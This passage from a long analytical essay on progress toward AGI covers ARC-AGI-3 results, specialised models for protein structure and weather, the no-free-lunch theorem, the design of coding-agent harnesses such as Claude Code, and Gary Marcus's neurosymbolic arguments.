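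The action count does not settle the matter either, because it excludes everything the model learned before the game began. People also arrive with years of experience of games and screens, but with far less than a company could give a model. The source of the skill would hardly matter under OpenAI's charter, but it matters a great deal to Chollet, who defines general intelligence by problems a system was neither designed nor trained for. The best way to find out where Astra's skill comes from would be to test it on games that have a different format and were made by new designers.

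### ARC Prize's verdict and Chollet's forecasts

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure and described the model as effectively at human parity on the test. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI. It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, all of which much of the real world lacks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

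Chollet's views have shifted as the scores have risen. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years by drawing so much attention to language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark a month after Astra's release, but the remark was not about Astra. Chollet later shortened his forecast for AGI from ten years to five, according to AI Fire's *François Chollet just halved the AGI timeline*, a newsletter report of an interview. He did so because models had begun to adapt to new problems, not because they had become larger. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he continued to argue that scaling alone had reached its limits.

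In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues still thought that AGI would need new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. Eight months later GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, had nearly completed the test they were then preparing. This is evidence against the strong limits reading, but it is weaker because OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's architecture and may have found some of those ideas. The small solvers are now much weaker evidence for that reading, because general-purpose models do far better on the same puzzles.

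Chollet's remaining criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Before Astra's release, a contributor to the forum thread predicted that models would score highly, Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test, and ARC-AGI-4 would follow. The criterion is open to that complaint, but a critic could win the argument by showing that the next set of tasks that are easy for people is no longer hard for AI on the day it appears. The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, so it did not meet that condition.

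## Protein structure and weather, two fields of specialised models

In mathematics and on the ARC puzzles, general-purpose models caught up with specialised ones within about two years. Protein structure and weather are harder tests for general-purpose models, because the data look nothing like text and scientists in both fields still rely on networks that do one kind of task. Any lasting advantage of specialised models should appear in these two fields.

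### The assumptions built into AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, and its function depends on the shape it folds into. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered the model in CASP14, a blind test on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

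Before the network runs, ordinary programs search databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein and align them so that corresponding positions share a column. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one in most species, but both charges are reversed in a few. A change at one position alone would have broken an attraction between them, so the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The network's accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 relatives.

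AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which makes 90,000 entries for a chain of 300. The entries have to be consistent with a real object. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. Leaving out scaling factors, one of these updates adds to the entry for amino acids i and j

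Σ a(i,k) · b(j,k), summed over every amino acid k

where a and b are vectors computed from the entries for (i,k) and (j,k). This doesn't force the distances to be consistent, but it makes consistency easier to learn.

The last stage treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. Its attention layers compare points, and the result stays the same if the whole protein turns or moves. A network without such layers would have to learn from examples that a rotated protein is the same protein.

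All this was valuable because laboratories had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in geometry with letting the network learn far more efficiently from this limited data.

### How much of this was necessary

AlphaFold 3 removed much of AlphaFold 2's protein-specific design. It also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, which rules specific to amino acids made harder. Abramson, Adler and colleagues explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024) that simplifying AlphaFold 2's last stage had made only a modest difference in tests. They replaced that stage with a diffusion network, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step, with no built-in treatment of rotation. They also cut the processing of aligned sequences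 to four small blocks. The pair table and its 48 processing blocks stayed largely the same.

A drawback of the simpler design was that the diffusion network tended to predict neat shapes for parts of a protein that have no fixed structure. The developers therefore trained it on predictions from an older AlphaFold, in which those parts appear as loose loops. AlphaFold 3 is still a specialised model, but it is broader than the strong single-purpose tools it was compared with, and it beat them in all but one of the categories tested.

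Apple's SimpleFold went further and dropped the alignments, the pair table and the geometric layers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, built it from standard transformer blocks and trained it by flow matching, a method common in image generation. If x is an atom's true position and ε a random starting point, training places the atom at

x(t) = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

and the network learns to predict the velocity x − ε. With a true coordinate of 10 and a random start at 2, the atom is at 4 when t is 0.25, and the correct velocity is 8. To predict a structure, the software starts from noise and repeatedly moves the atoms in small steps along the predicted velocities. Random rotations of the training structures took the place of the geometric layers.

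The table shows average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall predicted shape matches the known structure, where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold, an earlier model, also works without alignments but keeps the pair table.

| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

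SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but was well behind on the harder one. ESMFold was even further behind on the harder set despite having a pair table, so I would attribute more of SimpleFold's gap to the missing alignments than to the missing triangle updates.

 That is only a rough inference, because the models also had different training data.

SimpleFold also depends more on its predecessors than its plain design suggests. About 98% of its training structures were predictions by other models, including AlphaFold, and only about 160,000 came from experiments. A separate network, already trained on protein sequences, encodes each input. The results therefore show that an ordinary transformer can learn most of what a specialised model learned, but not that it could have done so from experimental structures alone, as AlphaFold 2 nearly did. Larger versions did better,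 but on CASP14 the first 3.6-fold increase in size added 0.063 to the score and the next 8-fold increase added only 0.046.

By 2026 the advantage had shifted further from specialised layers to specialised data. In May, Biohub, a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2. It builds on a protein language model trained, according to Biohub (2026), on about 2.8 billion sequences. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report its developers' claim that it beats AlphaFold 3 on complexes of interacting proteins. They also quote outside scientists who were impressed but wanted to know how it handles proteins unlike any already known.

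### GraphCast and the weather

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of physics to calculate how wind, heat and moisture move between them. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learns the changes from past weather instead. It works in steps of six hours:

1. The input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for each of about a million points on the globe.
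2. An encoder condenses these onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the Earth.
3. Sixteen layers pass information between connected nodes. Some connections are short and others span thousands of kilometres, so distant weather can have an effect within a few layers.
4. A decoder converts the result back to the original grid as a predicted change, which the software adds to the current state.
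5. The prediction becomes the next input. Forty rounds give a ten-day forecast.

GraphCast has only 36.7 million parameters and produces a forecast in under a minute on one chip. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

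Forecasting agencies have since adopted such models. ECMWF began running its own model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The US agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast that uses about 0.3% of the computation of its conventional one. Its forecasts of cyclone tracks were better than the conventional model's, but its forecasts of cyclone intensity were worse. NOAA also combined its AI and physics-based forecasts into one ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes, and found that it performed better than either kind alone.

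In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and others found that ECMWF's physics-based model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and similar networks. A network has to extrapolate to temperatures outside its training data, while the physical equations still hold there.

Like SimpleFold, GraphCast depends on older methods. It was trained on a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physics-based model, and each forecast needs a starting state produced in much the same way. GraphCast replaced the calculation that needed the most computing power, but not the whole system around it.

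### General-purpose models and proteins

General-purpose models made quick progress on proteins in the second half of 2026, but no published test compares them fairly with AlphaFold. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tested models on 12 recently released proteins, without alignments or built-in tools. Three predicted structure well above chance, but the study did not run AlphaFold on the same proteins. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coding agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse otherwise. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

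It is hard to tell how much of this ability is memory. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models rely on recall, but notes another benchmark in which frontier models beat the best automated methods from the early CASP contests. This is a low bar, since those contests date from the 1990s. Tu (2026) found in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* that Claude Fable 5.2, given the start of a little-studied bacterial protein, predicted the next amino acid better than every open protein language model in the test. The latest Claude models could also do this for proteins first made public in August 2026, which they can hardly have memorised. The GPT models showed no sign of the ability, so it probably came from Claude's training data and not from general intelligence.

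Designing a new protein is a different task from predicting the shape of an existing one. Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of about 22% to 35%. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) explains that Claude did this by running specialised models that protein designers already use. Claude's instructions were about 30,000 tokens long and covered which tools to use, when to use them and which scores to trust. *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) credits the results mainly to scoring the candidates with ESMFold2, which Claude's instructions specified.

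OpenAI tried to do more within the model. The company announced in November, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its models could design proteins using reasoning and code. For one target, the model proposed how a designed protein might interact with it, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes that would support this interaction. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026), compares this with the 19% originally reported for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. It adds that specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences for these designs and screened the candidates.

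An internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time on a computer benchmark for building a protein around a required fragment, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. That is a substantial lead for a general-purpose model, though a computer test is weaker evidence than a laboratory test. The models remained weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, according to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026) on the Japanese site oaoage. The laboratory success rates of OpenAI, Anthropic and RFdiffusion can't show which approach is best because they come from different targets and procedures.

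Even defining a fair weather-forecasting contest between a language model and a specialised model is difficult. One of GraphCast's input states contains about 235 million numbers, more than 200 times what fits in a million-token context. A language model would have to work from a summary, write a forecasting program or run a model such as GraphCast, and in the last two cases that program or model would do the forecasting.

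### The no-free-lunch theorem

People who expect specialised models to keep their advantage sometimes appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, as Leventov did in support of his parts list. David Wolpert proved a version for machine learning in 1996. Take a finite set of inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and show a learner the answers to some of them. Averaged with equal weight over every possible assignment of answers, its error rate on the inputs it has not seen is

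average error = ½

for every learner, however clever. Random guessing does equally well.

Four lamps in a row can illustrate both the theorem and its limits. Each lamp is on or off, which gives 16 patterns, and the learner sees the first three lamps and predicts the fourth. For each setting of the first three, the prediction is right for one of the two possible endings, so every learner is right in 8 of the 16 cases. Suppose that in the real world the lamps always either all match or alternate, which leaves four patterns.

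| Learner's rule for the fourth lamp | All 16 patterns | The 4 real patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the third | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite of the third | 50% | 50% |
| Continue whatever the first three did | 50% | 100% |

The third rule is more general than the two specialised rules and outperforms both in the structured world. The theorem still holds, but it averages over 12 patterns that never occur.

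*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this argument about real data using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, so nearly all possible problems are noise with nothing to learn. The problems people care about share a great deal of structure, of a kind that neural networks tend to favour. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out general intelligence any more than it rules out human intelligence.

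A weaker argument for specialisation still holds, which is that a model with a correct assumption built in needs less data than one that must learn it from examples, and can need less computation too. This helped AlphaFold 2 a great deal, because it had only 100,000 known structures to learn from. It still helps somewhat in weather forecasting, where there is only one atmosphere to observe and record-breaking events are rare by definition. The advantage shrinks as data accumulate, which is the pattern Sutton described in "The Bitter Lesson" and roughly what happened between AlphaFold 2 and SimpleFold.

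### Containing a skill or using a tool

Developers can build protein folding into a language model. In *RumiFold*, Lu and Bau (2026) trained a chat model to predict structures from its own internal vectors, with accuracy comparable to SimpleFold's. The same vectors helped the model describe what proteins do. This is the best argument for building a skill into a model instead of calling a separate tool, because the rest of the model's reasoning can then draw on the skill's internal workings and not only on its output.

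In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to SimpleFold's structure-predicting part and trained it on proteins. Its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro then fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. Mixing more ordinary text into the training might prevent much of this loss. But a developer would have to repeat the process for every specialised skill, while AlphaFold 2 can already predict a typical structure in about a minute on one graphics processor.

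None of the four main definitions of AGI requires a system to predict protein structures or the weather unaided. People can't do either in their heads, so biologists run AlphaFold and meteorologists use forecasting models, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. A general intelligence should be able to do the same, which includes choosing a suitable tool, noticing when the tool's answer is wrong and building a new tool when none exists.

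That standard is still demanding. The coding agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench* could hardly tell their good predictions from their bad ones, and the instructions given to Claude for protein design contained much of the expert judgement the task required. OpenAI's models did better in one respect by writing some of their own design programs. It would be more convincing if a general-purpose model built an accurate predictor for a field that has none, without experts telling it how.

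These weaknesses in judgement give some support to the limits reading, but the existence of AlphaFold or GraphCast gives it little. Specialised models remain cheaper and better tested in both fields, which fits the efficiency reading. An AGI would probably keep using them for the same reasons people do.

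## Coding agents, language models combined with ordinary programs

Programmers already work with general-purpose models that choose and use tools and respond when something goes wrong. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, combines a language model with software that lets it read and edit files, run programs and see the results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, considers Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the language model. He also thinks its success supports the limits reading.

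### How a coding agent works

Outsiders know how Claude Code works because of an accident on 31 March 2026, which Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, read the code and traced what happens when a user asks the agent to fix a failing test:

1. The harness sends the model the request, some general instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far.
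2. The model replies with a tool request, which is text in a fixed format. Here it might ask to run the test.
3. The harness checks the request against the user's rules, asks the user for permission if necessary, and runs the command.
4. The harness adds the output, such as an error message, to the conversation and calls the model again.
5. The model might then ask to read a file, change a line and rerun the test. Each request goes through the same steps.
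6. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

The model only produces text, and the harness does everything that affects the computer. The model works out how to fix the test, choosing each step itself because Claude Code has no separate planning program. In AlphaProof, by contrast, a search program decided which steps to try. Some other coding agents leave less to the model. Devin, for example, keeps explicit plans and task lists.

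Most of Claude Code's program deals with practical problems. Before each call to the model, up to five procedures shorten a conversation that has grown too long. The one that needs the least computation trims oversized tool outputs, and the one that needs the most has the model write a summary. The program also has an elaborate permission system, partly because users approve about 93% of the requests they see and evidently don't read them all carefully.

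Liu and colleagues cite a community estimate that only 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is infrastructure. This estimate counts lines of code and does not measure what the model contributes, as yoichiozaki points out in *claude code design space*. The model still matters, because the same harness would be of little use with a much weaker model.

### Marcus's argument

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach before neural networks, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by exact rules. A family tree with the rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" is one example, and any Python program is another. Neurosymbolic AI combines these methods with neural networks. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the definition of neurosymbolic AI is blurry, and Marcus himself calls it "a very large universe".

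Combining a neural network with an ordinary program can greatly reduce the training data needed. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao used a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were arranged. Mao's system reached 99% accuracy with 70,000 examples, while a network alone needed 700,000. With only 7,000 examples, Mao's system reached 92%.

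Marcus set out his case in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, an essay from April 2026. It has roughly four steps:

1. Claude Code, the best system of its kind, contains a great deal of symbolic code. At its centre is a "kernel" called print.ts, 3,167 lines long, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions.
2. Its success depends on this code. In his words, "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."
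3. Scaling up neural networks was therefore not enough, and even Anthropic had to turn to classical methods.
4. This vindicates the view Marcus has held for 25 years, that AI needs both neural networks and symbols.

He concludes that investors should reconsider how much they spend on scale. In the World Science Festival conversation *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he made the same argument about the whole industry. He said most recent progress had come from the harness, and "that harness is really symbolic AI".

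### What print.ts does

The detail about print.ts is the weakest part of the essay. Marcus says the file does pattern matching that Anthropic could not trust a language model to do. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, an article linked under his essay, gives the same line and branch counts and lists what the long function does. The function runs the agent, handles user interruptions, limits the request rate, logs in to Amazon's cloud service, loads plugins and switches between models. Most of this is housekeeping. A condition such as "if the user has pressed Ctrl+C, stop" doesn't replace a judgement that a language model would otherwise make. The article presents the function as an example of bad engineering and cites a programmer who thought it should be split into eight to ten modules.

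The function is probably not the centre of Claude Code either. bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) identifies the program's core as query.ts, which contains a 1,729-line loop. Liu and colleagues independently found that every way of using Claude Code leads to that loop. Anthropic's documentation describes a "print" option that runs the agent without a conversation, for use in scripts. The name print.ts suggests that the file serves this option. If so, a programmer chatting with Claude Code would hardly use it.

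Correcting this detail doesn't refute Marcus, because query.ts is an ordinary program too, but it does show that his first step needs a stricter definition of neurosymbolic AI. Every language model runs inside a simple loop that produces one token at a time. If any loop around a network counted, GPT-2 would have been neurosymbolic in 2019, and the term would exclude almost nothing. A more useful definition would require the symbolic part to do some of the reasoning, as the deduction engine in AlphaGeometry did.

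The leaked code does contain some pattern matching. To detect frustrated users, Claude Code searches their messages for a short list of swear words and terms such as "horrible". Defenders of this method told critics that it was faster and cheaper than asking a language model.

### Separating the model from the harness

The second step of the argument is the causal claim that Claude Code's success depends on its symbolic code. Marcus's essay offers no comparison to support it. A good test would run several models in each of several harnesses, to show how much results change with the model and how much with the harness. Published scores rarely cover every combination, but there is some useful evidence.

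*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, the command line. It has no planner and never shortens the conversation. The table shows the scores that four developers had reported by spring 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the approximate size of each program in the study.

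| Harness | Lines of code | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 80,000 to 110,000 | 77.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 5,000 | 74% or more |
| Claude Code | Over 500,000 | 72.7% |
| Codex | 1.1 million | 69.1% |

The developers used different models at different times, so the table can't show which harness is best. Still, it would be surprising for the smallest program to do this well if elaborate symbolic code were the main cause of success. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code in the larger programs is for other purposes, such as safety and user interfaces. About three fifths of the code in OpenCode, a popular harness, is for the apps and other software through which people use it.

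Mini-SWE-agent also works on newer coding tests such as DeepSWE. Moonshot AI notes that its Kimi K3 model scores 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent on the official DeepSWE leaderboard.

A better harness can still help a great deal. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lin and others used software to automatically improve a harness that initially offered only the command line. The final version scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also worked with other families of models. Most of the improvement came from better tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools. Rewriting the model's general instructions alone was not enough.

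The best evidence on how language models and ordinary programs interact comes from a related task, translating mathematical proofs into Lean. The AIProver add-on greatly improved both Claude Code and Codex, and widened Claude Code's lead from about 8 points to 17. The benefit of the software therefore seems to have depended on the agent's own ability. Both agents received the same help, so the lead should have shrunk if the software had done most of the reasoning. But this is only one test, and Claude Code and Codex differ in their harnesses as well as their models.

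Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games also depend on both the language model and the harness, the program around it. They rose when newer models used the same harness and when ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a different one.

Sometimes a model's effect on performance can't easily be separated from its harness's. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may become highly unstable if the harness doesn't pass all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it, because the company trained the model with that reasoning present. A poor score in an unfamiliar harness may therefore reflect a bad fit between model and harness.

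Mini-SWE-agent still combines a neural network with ordinary programs. Through the command line, it can use compilers, search programs and test suites, which together contain far more symbolic code than Claude Code does. Running a program also tracks every variable exactly, which language models do badly by themselves. There is therefore good evidence for Marcus's view if he means that coding agents depend on exact tools, but much weaker evidence that they depend on hundreds of thousands of lines of hand-designed control logic.

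### Learned tools and built-in reasoning

AlphaGeometry has a built-in symbolic reasoner, whose rules of deduction were written by its developers. Claude Code's developers instead gave its model a command line for using symbolic tools, and the model learned in training which command to try, how to interpret an error and when to write a new program. It can use the same skills to work on a website, a compiler or a spreadsheet, without a new set of rules for each.

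The neural network also wrote much of the symbolic code in Claude Code. In December 2025 Boris Cherny, the product's lead engineer, said that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to the product over the previous thirty days, as quoted by Tech Trenches. Anthropic never defined such percentages precisely, and people still decided what to build. Even so, it is odd to treat this code as something engineers added because the network could not process symbols.

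Marcus could fairly reply that a program is symbolic whoever wrote it, and that its reliability comes from exact execution. But his argument would then be that computer programs are useful, which few people who work on neural networks would dispute.

Marcus's response to GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as finding it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product "explicitly creates" symbolic models of a world and manipulates them. Marcus was presumably referring to the compact notes that Astra wrote while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those notes are good evidence that explicit symbols help with planning, but they are also evidence that a trained model can produce such symbols itself, which weakens the case for building them in.

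Marcus said his response was very tentative. He called the robustness of the new ability "THE key question", expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and was disappointed that OpenAI had explained so little of how the system works. The lack of explanation matters because if Astra contains an undisclosed symbolic component, the notes are better evidence for his view than they appear.

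Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", objects to the whole approach. He told Nature in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." His objection to manual crafting applies more to a program that tells a model how to debug software step by step than to a command line. The debugging program contains its designers' knowledge of debugging and may get in the way of a better model, while a command line contains almost no such knowledge and a better model can do more with it.

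Claude Code's design mostly follows Sutton's advice. Liu and colleagues conclude that Anthropic put its effort into infrastructure and avoided explicit planners because it assumed that better models gain more from a rich working environment than from constraints on their choices. The same product could therefore be cited to support either Marcus or Sutton. One exception to Sutton's lesson is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which still combines a neural network with a conventional search through legal moves. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks the whole argument is a distraction: "I'm a magpie. I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

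### Whether Marcus's claim has changed

Critics accuse Marcus of first calling neural networks the wrong approach and later claiming victory because they need tools. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a July 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, one user called Marcus's praise for models that run Python a "surrender". By that standard, the user added, the big AI companies had been "winning" for him since 2022.

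In experiments published in 1998, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit. The networks could usually copy new numbers with that ending, but failed when the last digit was different. A person sees that the rule is f(x) = x for any x. Marcus concluded that networks of this type generalise well near their training examples and poorly beyond them, and that a mind needs operations on variables. His 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, argued for combining neural networks with such operations.

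Marcus has long argued for adding to neural networks rather than abandoning them. In 2018 he wrote that other techniques must supplement deep learning if it is to reach AGI. A user in the Hacker News discussion accused him of changing his position, then withdrew the charge after seeing what he wrote that year. In a post on X that traeai reproduces, Marcus also denied that he regards the laboratories' use of harnesses as a failure.

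Marcus's opponents did sometimes make the strong claim he attacks. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, his 2025 essay, available from Neon Vagabond, quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2020 that "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything."

Marcus's forecasts are harder to defend. In July 2024 he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though without disappearing completely. Less than two years later he called a product built around a generative model the biggest advance since such models appeared. The writer Scott Alexander had pointed to a similar pattern in Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, observing that later versions of GPT fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's published lists. Marcus replied that better scores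 on particular examples did not mean the underlying problem had gone away.

It now takes less to count as a vindication. The networks of 1998 could not represent the rule "copy any number", whereas a current model can write and run a one-line program that returns its input. The program gives the right answer for every number, but it does not show whether the network itself has learned to operate on variables, which was Marcus's original question.

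### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

Robotics provides a more direct comparison between a neurosymbolic system and a network trained to do the whole task. Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University released one in February 2026, and Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports the results. The task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n pieces takes

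2ⁿ − 1 moves

which is 7 for three pieces and 15 for four. A single rule solves every size. To move a stack, first move everything above the largest piece out of the way, then move the largest piece, then put the rest back on top of it.

The end-to-end systems were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The neurosymbolic system used neural networks to recognise patterns and a symbolic planner to choose the moves.

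| | Neurosymbolic system | Better of two VLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% |

The neurosymbolic system also used far less energy, by a factor of nearly 100.

The neurosymbolic system has a large and clear advantage with three blocks. The four-block result is harder to interpret because a longer task gives a robot more chances to drop something. If every move were equally likely to succeed, a system that completes 7 moves 34% of the time would complete 15 only about 10% of the time, even if it knew the right plan. The VLAs' failure may therefore be due as much to clumsiness as to poor planning. The same calculation predicts 90% for the neurosymbolic system, so it also did somewhat worse on the unfamiliar version than the extra length would explain.

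The Tower of Hanoi also suits a planner unusually well because its rules are few and exact. The system is purpose-built, as Marcus acknowledges, which makes it more like AlphaFold than Claude Code. He says he would prefer a general system that can work out what each situation requires.

Later work suggests that both the energy saving and the weakness of end-to-end models depend on the circumstances. *SkipVLA* (2026) kept two general robot models but used classical planning to skip some of their steps in simple pick-and-place tasks, which reduced their energy use by 29% and 52%. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning, without a symbolic planner, to raise an end-to-end model's success on a set of long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. Those tasks did not test whether the model could extend a rule to a larger puzzle, so the result doesn't contradict Duggan's, but it does show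 that an end-to-end model's low score may be due to insufficient training.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a more general combination. A model that handles images and text looks for the facts relevant to a household task and writes them in a formal planning language. A symbolic planner then finds the sequence of actions. Success rates were between 90% and 99.5% in two simulated environments, well above those of models that did everything themselves. The model writes a new problem description for each task, which is closer to what Marcus wants, though simulated homes are much tidier than real ones.

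### What the present paradigm includes

If the present paradigm means a neural network working alone, without files, a compiler or an interpreter, then Marcus is right that it has not been enough for professional programming, and Hinton's 2020 remark, taken literally, looks wrong. But the leading companies have already moved beyond the paradigm defined this way, so its limits are little evidence about whether their current methods can reach AGI.

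If the paradigm instead means large networks that are trained by prediction and reinforcement learning and can learn to use any software people use, then Claude Code belongs to it, and Claude Code's success can't be evidence that the paradigm has failed. Marcus's critics are right under this definition, but by accepting it they give up the claim that a network needs nothing else.

The remaining disagreement is about whether developers or models have to supply the reasoning. Marcus would have a strong case if models could not learn or write their own symbolic procedures and developers had to keep designing them for each new kind of problem. In coding, the evidence is mostly against this. A model with a command line does much of what the elaborate products do, and models now write much of their own harnesses. This supports the weak form of the limits reading, in which networks work better with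 tools. It also supports the progress reading, because skill with a command line carries over to many kinds of task. The robot experiments fit the efficiency reading better, since planners saved energy and an end-to-end model improved greatly with more training.

Marcus's point about reliability is harder to dismiss. He noted in April that Claude Code still made many mistakes and that users could not trust it. His case will weaken if better models need fewer hand-written checks to do the same work safely. If models need more checks as they improve, he will have found a limit that more training does not remove.

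## Designs meant to replace the transformer

Marcus proposes adding symbols to neural networks, and the developers of hybrid models add recurrent layers to transformers. Other researchers doubt that any such combination will be enough for AGI. They want to change what a network learns to predict, or to let it keep learning after release. Some of them have left Meta or OpenAI to work on these ideas.

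In a survey for the March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (AAAI 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). The report's experts named several missing abilities, including long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

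The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because it came out four months before general-purpose models reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad and 18 months before GPT-6 Astra. The phrase "current approaches" is also so broad that someone who expected AGI to need better reinforcement learning could have given the same answer as someone who expected the transformer to fail.

Since then, prominent people have changed their minds in both directions. Chollet halved his forecast of the time left until AGI, while Jerry Tworek, a researcher who spent seven years at OpenAI, came to believe a model that can't keep learning will never be AGI.

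### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026.

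The missing ability, according to LeCun, is predicting what an action will do in the physical world before taking it. He thinks an intelligent agent has to learn this by watching the world, not only by reading about it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea in 1943, before AI was a field. He proposed that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out possible actions on it. AI researchers call a network that does this a world model.

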